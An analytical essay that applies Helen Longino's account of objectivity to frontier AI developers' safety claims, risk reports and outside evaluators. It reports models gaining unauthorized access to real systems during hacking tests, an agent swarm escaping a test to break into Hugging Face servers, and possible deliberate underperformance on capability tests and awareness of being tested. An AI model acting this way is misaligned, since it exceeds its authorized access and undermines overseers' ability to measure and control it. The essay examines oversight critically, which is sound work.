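# What institutional structures would make claims that an AI model is safe objectively credible?

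## What is a developer claiming when it says a model is safe?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish safety claims, which state that a given model, in a given use, carries no more than an acceptable risk of harm. They claim, for instance, that a model could not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, or that it is unlikely to sabotage the company's own research. Much of the evidence for these claims stays inside the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Legislators and customers therefore have to decide how much to trust a safety claim without checking it themselves, and have to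 rely on whoever did check it.

A developer who calls a model safe means that its risk is acceptably low, not that it is zero. The claim combines an estimate of how large the risk is with a judgment about how much risk people should accept, and testing can help only with the estimate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit: risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million. Anthropic's published verdicts mostly use words such as "low" instead. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

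Anthropic has also changed what it promises about those risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has presented its more ambitious safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. It now promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may also argue that the marginal risk is small, meaning that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A company could honestly make that argument about a model it considers dangerous. Readers therefore need to find out whether a developer that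 calls a model "safe" means that the risk is small or that it is worth taking.

A model can pose low risk even if it has crossed a warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

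### Where safety cases came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Assurance had traditionally meant following specific design rules. Under the newer approach, a regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that the plant meets it. In Britain, the railways followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Aviation and the makers of self-driving cars use safety cases too.

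Safety cases are widely used. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they work, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them on face validity.

A safety case has four parts. The objectives state what must hold for the system to be safe enough, the arguments give reasons to think that it does, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case applies. A developer that shows only that it ran the best available tests has made a claim about its own process, but a complete safety case must end with a claim about an outcome, the level of risk. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

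Before frontier developers turned to safety cases, they wrote safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring and limiting the dangers of their models. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023 and promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Sixteen companies later agreed to publish frameworks before an international summit in 2025, and frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But a framework covers all of a company's frontier models, and it may not explain why following it would make any particular model safe. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers close this gap with safety cases, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later wrote templates for them.

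Some safety engineers think that AI developers left out the best part of the safety case when they borrowed it from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers in those industries build the case from the start of development until the system retires. Safety cases for frontier models concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer has tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument for its safety.

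Anthropic now gives outsiders a risk report, a document in which a developer states and defends its judgement of the risks from its models. It issued the first under its current policy in February 2026 and plans a new one every three to six months. Each covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks, whereas a safety case covers a single system. The report sets out the routes to catastrophe the company considered, its test results, the protections in place and an overall verdict. The company's own experts draft it, colleagues comment, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, the first being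 that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or reviews claims about it. The amount of work this involves varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report.

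Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red team might spend days looking for a prompt that gets a model to give instructions it should refuse. Finding one proves that the weakness exists, but to judge an unsuccessful search, readers need to know how hard the team tried.

### What a failed test shows

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model as a programming assistant and worries that customers could use it to break into computer networks. Its staff set up forty practice networks and instruct the model to break into them, and it fails every time. They write that, since the model failed their test, it cannot break into a company's network.

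The developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed to break into any of forty practice networks. The developer reasons that a model that could break into a real network would have broken into at least one of these. Writers on safety cases call this an inability argument. It holds only if the test drew out the model's full ability and resembled real use. The staff may have given the model ten minutes where an attacker would give it a week, or withheld a tool that any attacker would install. The model may also have deliberately underperformed. And if every practice network had no security mistakes, the forty failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't break into an office network where somebody has left a password on a shared drive.

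If another team repeats the exercise with a week for each network and the model gets into six, the first team's log still shows forty failures, but readers can no longer assume that the first test gave the model enough time. The philosopher of science Helen Longino calls this kind of belief a background assumption. It connects evidence to the conclusion somebody draws from it, and it is often unstated. Two honest people can draw different conclusions about the model from the same forty failures because they disagree about whether the test was adequate.

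A good safety case states some of these assumptions. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and must write a new case once that allowance runs out. Other assumptions go unstated. Feakins and colleagues found a template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between, so a critic has no stated reasoning to dispute. Habli and colleagues object that work on frontier safety cases studies what a model can do in isolation from any particular setting, although harm also requires a person with the motive and resources to act on it.

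The newest models often present the opposite difficulty, because they pass the tests. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from those tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic as well as on its tests. In August, Anthropic reported less confidence in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When a test can no longer distinguish a strong model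 from a stronger one, evaluators have to rely more on expert judgement, whose assumptions are harder to list than those behind a score.

### Why a careful developer is not enough

Even a scrupulous and sincere developer is arguing its own case, and people who argue a case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion its authors already hold. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 as a warning that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Lapses of this kind can be small. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Anthropic was using the survey to support a verdict of very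 low risk, so the error presumably helped its case, though it could have been unintentional.

Developers also gain from a favourable verdict, since a model earns nothing while it waits for clearance. Anthropic recognises this problem in its rules for outside reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and no family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. The employees who draft the report are very unlikely to meet those conditions.

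Anthropic has committed to showing the full report to at least 200 employees and asking for internal criticism of its methods. Colleagues can catch mistakes this way, but they will have more trouble catching an assumption they all share. METR found that the argument in the February report depended on whether AI could fully automate research, and overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before then.

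Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a plainer case. During tests of hacking skill, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organization. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its staff were diligent and had every means of looking, but they still took months to discover that they were wrong about their own test.

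### True, sincere and credible

People who argue over whether to trust an AI company often confuse three properties of its safety claims. A claim is true if the risk is as low as the developer states. It is sincere if the developer believes it. As a working definition, it is objectively credible if it has passed enough scrutiny that outsiders have good reason to believe it, whatever they think of the developer.

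METR's review of the February report shows that a safety claim can be true without being credible. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. But they found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, partly because the survey was small and its questions coarse, and wrote that on that evidence alone they would probably have disagreed. They agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The claim was therefore probably true in February, and there is no reason to suppose that Anthropic doubted it, but the report alone did not give outsiders good enough reason to believe it.

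A developer's sincerity does not guarantee that its safety claim is correct. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, and how the company downgraded its February verdict in August. Anthropic may well have believed that verdict when it published it.

Outsiders cannot verify a developer's sincerity, and a deceptive developer would profess it in the same words. Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei acknowledges something similar in her foreword to the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), writing that the company has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". An objectively credible claim would require much less faith, because readers who distrust the company would have the same grounds for believing it as readers who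 admire it. The definition relies heavily on scrutiny, though, and even a friendly colleague's read-through is a form of scrutiny. Longino proposes that criticism justifies this kind of belief only within a community that meets certain conditions.

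## How can objectivity belong to a community and not to a person?

Longino argues that objectivity belongs first of all to a community, which is objective to the extent that its members can criticize one another's reasoning and change their beliefs as a result. People usually use the word for a person who is impartial or a statement that fits the facts. She set out the argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and developed it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). Both books are about the sciences, so using them to judge a company's claim about its own product extends her account beyond the cases she had in mind.

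### Why one careful person is not enough

Longino starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. In her 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she writes that the data may consist of a correlation, while the hypothesis states that one thing causes another. Researchers cannot deduce causation from correlation by logic alone, so they have to rely on a background assumption.

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of researchers who find that a certain hormone and a certain kind of behaviour tend to occur together. They can conclude that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones regulate the bodily processes in which they occur. If the hormone is instead a by-product of those processes, the correlation gives no reason to think that it causes anything, even if the measurements are flawless. Similarly, the developer that tested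 its model on forty practice networks had to assume that the test was long enough.

Researchers take such assumptions for granted, so even a conscientious researcher who rechecks her work will probably make them again. Her values and interests can therefore influence her conclusions even if she is honest. Longino, quoted in Levisohn (2001), asks what then protects knowledge from being "the arbitrary expression of subjective desires".

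She answers that other people can challenge a researcher's assumptions. A colleague who does not share an assumption is more likely to notice it and ask for a reason. The researcher must then defend, modify or abandon it, and if they don't, someone else may. Some communities are much better at examining assumptions than others, so objectivity comes in degrees.

In *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, Eigi (2015) explains that Longino separates two kinds of objectivity: representing the world truthfully, and relying on criteria that are not merely somebody's preference. Her argument concerns only the second, so a community could be objective in her sense and still be wrong.

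Colleagues can still miss an assumption that they all share. Longino accepts this and adds that good procedures for criticism may even strengthen such an assumption, because it will appear to have survived criticism. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of justification. A claim is justified in a narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective available within the community, and in a broad sense if it has also survived criticism from outside. Criticism from Anthropic's own employees could therefore give its risk reports narrow justification at most.

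She thinks people may keep an assumption after a critic points it out, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's own values and goals. But they have to acknowledge that they could reasonably have assumed something else, and hold their conclusions with less confidence. A developer could apply this rule quite easily. A developer that cannot show that ten minutes per network was long enough can still publish its result, but it has to say "failed within ten minutes" instead of "cannot".

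### Hunters, gatherers and stone tools

Longino's best-known example comes from the study of human evolution. Many anthropologists once explained the development of the human species by hunting, which they attributed to men. They thought that hunting required tools, planning and cooperation, and so drove the growth of human intelligence. In the 1970s feminist scientists entered the field and developed a rival account, in which the crucial behaviour was women gathering plants.

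Both groups had much the same evidence, including ancient chipped stones that don't show who made them. In *Science as Social Knowledge*, Longino describes how each side interpreted the stones. An anthropologist who assumes that hunting was the crucial behaviour will take them as evidence that men invented tools for killing and preparing animals. One who assumes that gathering was crucial will take them as evidence that women, who already used sticks and other perishable tools to collect and prepare plants, were adding stone tools.

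Rolin (2021), in *Tensions Among Ideals*, stresses that both accounts depended on values, because both gave one sex the central part in the evolution of the whole species. The feminist scientists did not prove that women had invented tools, but they made it much harder to treat the hunting account as if it followed from the stones alone. An anthropologist who had measured every stone with perfect care could have missed the account's dependence on values for decades, particularly if all her colleagues also thought of early humans as hunters.

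Longino does not conclude that women see such matters more clearly. According to Eigi, she holds that nobody is fully impartial and that a community has to achieve objectivity by combining many partial views. Standpoint theorists go further than she does, because they think that people in marginal positions can develop special insight into the workings of power.

### The four conditions

Conversation alone is not enough to make a group objective, because its members can talk for years and only spread the most powerful one's prejudice to everyone else. Longino requires that members act as "genuine and mutual checks" on one another, and she names four conditions that make this possible.

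**Venues.** A community needs "publicly recognized forums", such as scientific journals and conferences, where people can criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A community fails this condition if people voice their doubts only in private, or if critics may question a result but not the method behind it. Without such a forum, someone who thinks that ten minutes was too short a test may be heard by only a few people, and not by those relying on the test.

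Under the **uptake** condition, a community's "beliefs and theories must change over time" in response to criticism, so tolerating dissent is not enough. A company that thanks its critics and then ignores what they say does not meet this condition. Longino doesn't require that every critic win the argument, and it is difficult to decide which criticisms deserve an answer. But if criticism never affects what people believe, a belief's survival is no reason to accept it.

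The community must have **publicly recognized standards** for evaluating theories, hypotheses and observational practices. Critics must appeal to these standards to show that their criticism matters to the community's goals. Members must therefore attend to relevant criticism, but they may ignore complaints that have no bearing on those goals. Under this condition, a researcher cannot decide privately that her own work has succeeded. Anybody may apply the standards, including outsiders who do not accept all of them.

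People may also criticize the standards themselves, as long as they hold some other standards or goals fixed. Longino's own essay does this. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had listed values that guide scientists' choice between theories, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth of scope. Longino compiled a different list from feminist writing about science, which includes novelty and a preference for theories that recognize many different kinds of thing. Only accuracy, which Longino calls empirical adequacy, appears on both lists. A scientist who prefers the simpler of two theories may therefore think she is following reason alone, when another careful scientist could prefer the theory that recognizes more kinds of thing.

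**Tempered equality** requires agreement to come from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power or from excluding people who disagree. A field fails this condition if, for instance, everyone adopts a professor's view because the professor controls the grants. Outsiders then can't tell whether the view survived criticism or nobody dared to criticize it.

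Longino has changed the wording of this condition. According to Thompson's summary in *The Deep Sociality of Science*, in 1990 she asked for equality of intellectual authority among "qualified practitioners". The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that the word "qualified" undermined the condition by conceding that not everybody deserves equal respect on scientific questions. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, replies that Goldman misunderstood the condition, which is meant to stop power and exclusion from producing a consensus. Longino's 1996 essay states explicitly that she did not mean that everybody, whatever their training or past record, should have equal authority on every matter.

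By her second book, Helen Longino was writing of "tempered" equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains that any perspective is initially presumed capable of contributing, but that people can lose equal standing if they don't engage with criticism or respond to it. A student who finds a serious flaw in a test of an AI model should therefore get as careful a hearing as the company's chief scientist would. If the company answers her and she repeats the objection without addressing the answer, it may reasonably stop listening, and the same rule applies to the chief scientist.

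Real communities satisfy these conditions only partly, and the conditions can conflict. Rolin points out that a community benefits from critics with varied outlooks, but that its standards exclude critics who do not share enough of them. Members who insist on more standards will hear fewer kinds of criticism, but with too few standards they could not agree on what counts as a good objection or reply.

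### Popper, Merton and Douglas

Philosophers before Longino also thought that knowledge depends on criticism. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people need free discussion because every human mind is fallible. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper made criticism the centre of his philosophy of science. He held that scientists can refute a theory by finding unfavourable observations, but cannot establish one by collecting favourable ones.

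Longino thinks that Popper wavered between two ideas of criticism. Sometimes he treated it as logic, where a scientist works out what a theory implies and compares this with observation. One competent person could do that alone. At other times he described rival scientists looking for faults in each other's theories. Longino objects that logic can't settle whether a theory is false, because scientists can connect the same theory to the same data through different assumptions. If a prediction fails, the theory may be false, or the instrument may have been faulty. Popper's logic doesn't determine which, and he said little about how a community should decide.

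The sociologist Robert Merton had already attributed impartiality to institutions in a 1942 essay that described four norms of science. Scientists judge work by impersonal criteria, share their results, answer to their peers, and practise "organized scepticism", which exempts nothing from scrutiny. He thought the necessary disinterestedness came from scientists' scrutiny of one another, not from dispassion about their own work. Longino's conditions overlap a good deal with his norms, but she puts more weight on whether scrutiny changes anybody's mind and whether the people doing it differ in their assumptions. A field could follow Merton's norms and still interpret every chipped stone as a hunter's tool if its members all shared that assumption.

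Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, distinguished eight meanings of "objectivity" in 2004 and argued that none of them reduces to the others. People may call a result objective because they can reliably use it to bring about other effects, or because several independent methods lead to it. They may call a thinker objective because she does not let her wishes take the place of evidence, because she keeps values out of her reasoning altogether, or because she takes a balanced position among competing values. They may call a group's result objective because the procedure gives the same answer whoever carries it out, because observers agree, or because they agree after arguing with one another.

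Following a fixed procedure helps support a safety claim, since a benchmark that gives the same score whoever runs it prevents some kinds of cheating. But if the benchmark sets a ten-minute limit that is too short, everyone who runs it will make the same mistake. Agreement among independent methods is better evidence, although the people who devised the methods may have shared an assumption. Reliable use is perhaps the most convincing evidence, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model.

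Safety claims can't be entirely free of values, because whoever calls a model safe has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Koskinen notes in *Values and Objectivity* that it has probably generated more literature than any other objection to value-free science. A false assurance that a model cannot help make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths, while a false alarm might cost a company some months of sales. People who weigh these harms differently may demand different amounts of evidence even when they agree on every test result.

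Outsiders also want a safety claim to fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* explains that philosophers sometimes describe this kind of objectivity as a "view from nowhere", a picture of the world that does not depend on anybody's perspective. But nobody can check a claim against a model's future behaviour, so outsiders can only ask how well people have examined the evidence and the reasoning.

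A safety claim therefore needs the kind of objectivity that comes from argument among people who can find each other's mistakes. Repeatable procedures and independent methods are among the things they argue about. Koskinen suggests that when people call something objective, they mean that others can safely rely on it because somebody has effectively reduced the important risks of error that come from human imperfection. Whether somebody has reduced those risks is most of what a legislator or customer needs to know when deciding whether to rely on a developer's word.

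### Does Longino need perfect people?

Justin Biddle argued in 2009 that Longino's account is less social than it appears. Eigi reconstructs his argument before answering it. Uptake could mean that a community as a whole responds to criticism, or that most of its members do. Biddle thinks Longino must mean the members, partly because he believes she shares Mill's ideal of a wise person who listens to everything anyone could say against him. An ideal member of Longino's community could then question any of her own beliefs and weigh every objection fairly. Someone who could do that would not strictly need other people, though they might save her time, so objectivity would belong to individuals.

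Eigi answers that even a perfectly open-minded person could not be objective alone. Such a person would have to apply standards, and people learn to do that by taking part in a shared practice, since no written rule covers every case. Standards also change. A medical researcher who trained before randomized trials became the norm, and then worked alone, would not know that her standards of evidence were out of date. She would also have nobody to tell her when she applied a standard wrongly. Eigi draws here on the philosopher Martin Kusch, who observes that other people can surprise us with objections in a way that our past selves cannot.

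Eigi also denies that Longino ever had such a person in mind. Longino describes real researchers, whose time and place limit what they can question, and she says an individual's objectivity consists in taking part in "the collective give-and-take of critical discussion". If a stubborn author refuses to correct a claim, somebody else can correct it and the community can accept the correction. Stubborn people can even be useful. Mill himself thought the best case for an unpopular opinion comes from people who really believe it, and that calmer bystanders benefit from watching the quarrel. Eigi concedes that some tension remains, because a community cannot respond to criticism unless at least some of its members do.

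This seems the better reading of Longino, and it implies that the people who write an AI company's safety claims can be partisan, as long as other people are able to correct those claims. But while a scientist who ignores a good criticism cannot stop her colleagues from accepting it, a developer that ignores one can release the model anyway unless a law prevents it.

Miriam Solomon has also criticized Longino for relying too heavily on individuals. She thinks a scientific community can be rational even if none of its members is, as long as it ends up choosing the theories with the most empirical success. Wray objects that people could only discover afterwards whether they had been rational in this sense. Longino's conditions let them check whether they have responded to criticism while there is still time to respond. This is an advantage of Longino's account for judging safety claims, because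 a community that could only assess its reasoning afterwards might discover its mistakes through a catastrophe.

### Circularity, dogmatism and relativism

If critics have to appeal to the community's standards, it is unclear who can criticize those standards. Anna Leuschner has argued that Longino's reasoning is circular. An objective community must include all the relevant perspectives, but identifying them requires objective standards, which can come only from an objective community. Leuschner fears that in practice the existing members will use their standards to keep newcomers out. She would settle the membership of expert bodies by political decision, case by case, and gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a successful example.

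Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, thinks that the circle disappears if sharing standards means being answerable to one another rather than holding identical rules. Newcomers then need only recognize that they and the others owe each other a response. Her example is a 2005 assessment of the Arctic climate. Indigenous people with no scientific training reviewed and wrote parts of the report, and they knew things about snow, ice and seasonal weather that the scientists did not. Eigi argues that the project could succeed because each side treated the other's contributions as something it had to answer. She warns that a political decision to invite laypeople is not always enough, since experts can ignore or steer them.

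Other critics accuse Longino of dogmatism about standards of argument. Kristina Rolin replies by treating Longino's account as a theory of when people are justified in believing something in a given context. On this theory, people can accept a standard by default without being dogmatic, as long as they defend or revise it once somebody gives a good reason to doubt it. Rolin also responds to the complaint that nobody has shown Longino's conditions to work in practice. She argues that the conditions make people more responsible for what they believe, and that this is enough to justify them. That answer may not satisfy somebody who wants evidence that this kind of criticism makes safety claims more accurate.

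Philip Kitcher accuses Longino of relativism, claiming that she reduces truth to whatever the right sort of community accepts. Wray replies that Longino's conditions separate knowledge from mere opinion and do not define truth by agreement. People choose how to classify things, but once they have chosen, it is not up to them which descriptions are correct. Developers could decide what to call a "successful break-in", for example, but whether the model had managed one would then be a question of fact.

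The other form concerns moral values, and whether Longino must welcome racists and sexists if she wants a diversity of values. In her 2021 essay, Rolin argues that Longino need not, because tempered equality is itself incompatible with views on which some people do not deserve a hearing, and does not protect speech that undermines this equality.

Longino acknowledges that some relativity remains, since a theory acceptable to one community at one time need not be acceptable to another, or to the same community later. For many subjects she is content with several accounts that can't be combined, but she recognizes that this is not always enough. People who build stores for nuclear waste cannot leave the strength of their materials uncertain, but they could also cause a disaster by acting before they had considered the different frameworks for estimating it. She asks advisory panels to allow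 for the possibility that more than one account is right, but does not work out how. Anyone deciding whether a company may release an AI model faces the same problem, because the answer has to be yes or no, perhaps with restrictions.

Kirstin Borgerson accepts Longino's approach but thinks the conditions need amending. Drawing on what medical researchers have learned recently, she gives diversity of viewpoint a central role and makes three of the four conditions more specific. She uses the amended version to answer Goldman's suggestion that science needs a "healthy dogmatism" and to address the worry that companies can manufacture uncertainty by paying people to question results that harm their business. Both issues could arise with AI models. A developer might claim that it must stop answering critics at some point to get anything done, and its rivals might have commercial reasons to keep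 criticizing. Borgerson's demand for more detail is also sensible, because Longino does not say in her condition about venues how quickly a criticism must appear or how much a critic must be able to see.

A reader can nevertheless turn the four conditions into questions to put to any safety claim:

1. Where can people publicly criticize the evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning behind the claim?
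2. What have the developer and those who rely on the claim changed because of criticism?
3. By what openly stated standards can anyone judge the claim and the objections to it, and can people challenge those standards?
4. Does a critic's influence depend on the quality of her contribution, or on money, power and position?

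## Who may criticize a safety claim, and what do they get to see?

Longino wrote about sciences in which a trained reader can usually find a rival's evidence in a journal. Critics of a safety claim often need the developer's permission to see the evidence, and that permission comes with conditions. The table lists the possible critics, starting with those closest to the developer.

| Critic | Who lets them in | What they can examine | What can stop them from speaking |
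|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Their employer | Whatever their job gives them access to | Confidentiality agreements, dismissal |
| Invited evaluators | The developer, one project at a time | The model, sometimes its reasoning and some documents | Their contract, hope of another invitation |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, for weeks or longer | Internal tools, unreleased models, some of the staff | Redactions, loss of access |
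| Government institutes | The developer, mostly by voluntary agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes without their safeguards | Confidentiality, official secrecy |
| Uninvited researchers | Nobody | Public products and models they can download | Account bans, fear of a lawsuit |
| Affected businesses and people | Nobody | Their own systems and experience | Not knowing that a model was involved |

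### The developer's own staff

Employees can read the test logs and may know which colleagues doubted the result. But they have signed confidentiality agreements, many own shares in the company, and the company can fire them. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise.

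In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three denied the accusation in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

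According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail.

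Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will probably share fewer of them with evaluators. But the researchers also wrote that what people had heard about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know which message broke the rules may avoid sending any that might. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI had let it investigate.

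Whistleblower laws protect some employees. Since January 2026, California has forbidden frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The rule covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The rule doesn't protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, even if the evaluators work in the developer's offices. The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

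### Evaluators whom the developer invites

An invited evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show, and that varies widely. Until recently, outsiders often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. But for METR's early 2026 report on internal AI agents, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while it works on a problem).

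Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need access to more than the finished model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model may do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, perhaps months before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and testers cannot learn about those by questioning the model. And models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

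Invited evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a developer can influence a current evaluation because the evaluator hopes for future access.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared these outsiders to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with independent auditors or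 evaluators.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least a billion dollars in embedded evaluation over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR had begun work inside the company. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

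OpenAI's programme, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. It has four partners:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the means by which people control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run.
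- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it discloses that OpenAI must approve each of its people and decides on every request for further access.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

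Researchers quickly noticed that this fell short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets very far. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman has not yet kept his pledge, although, as Mowshowitz also says, nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone.

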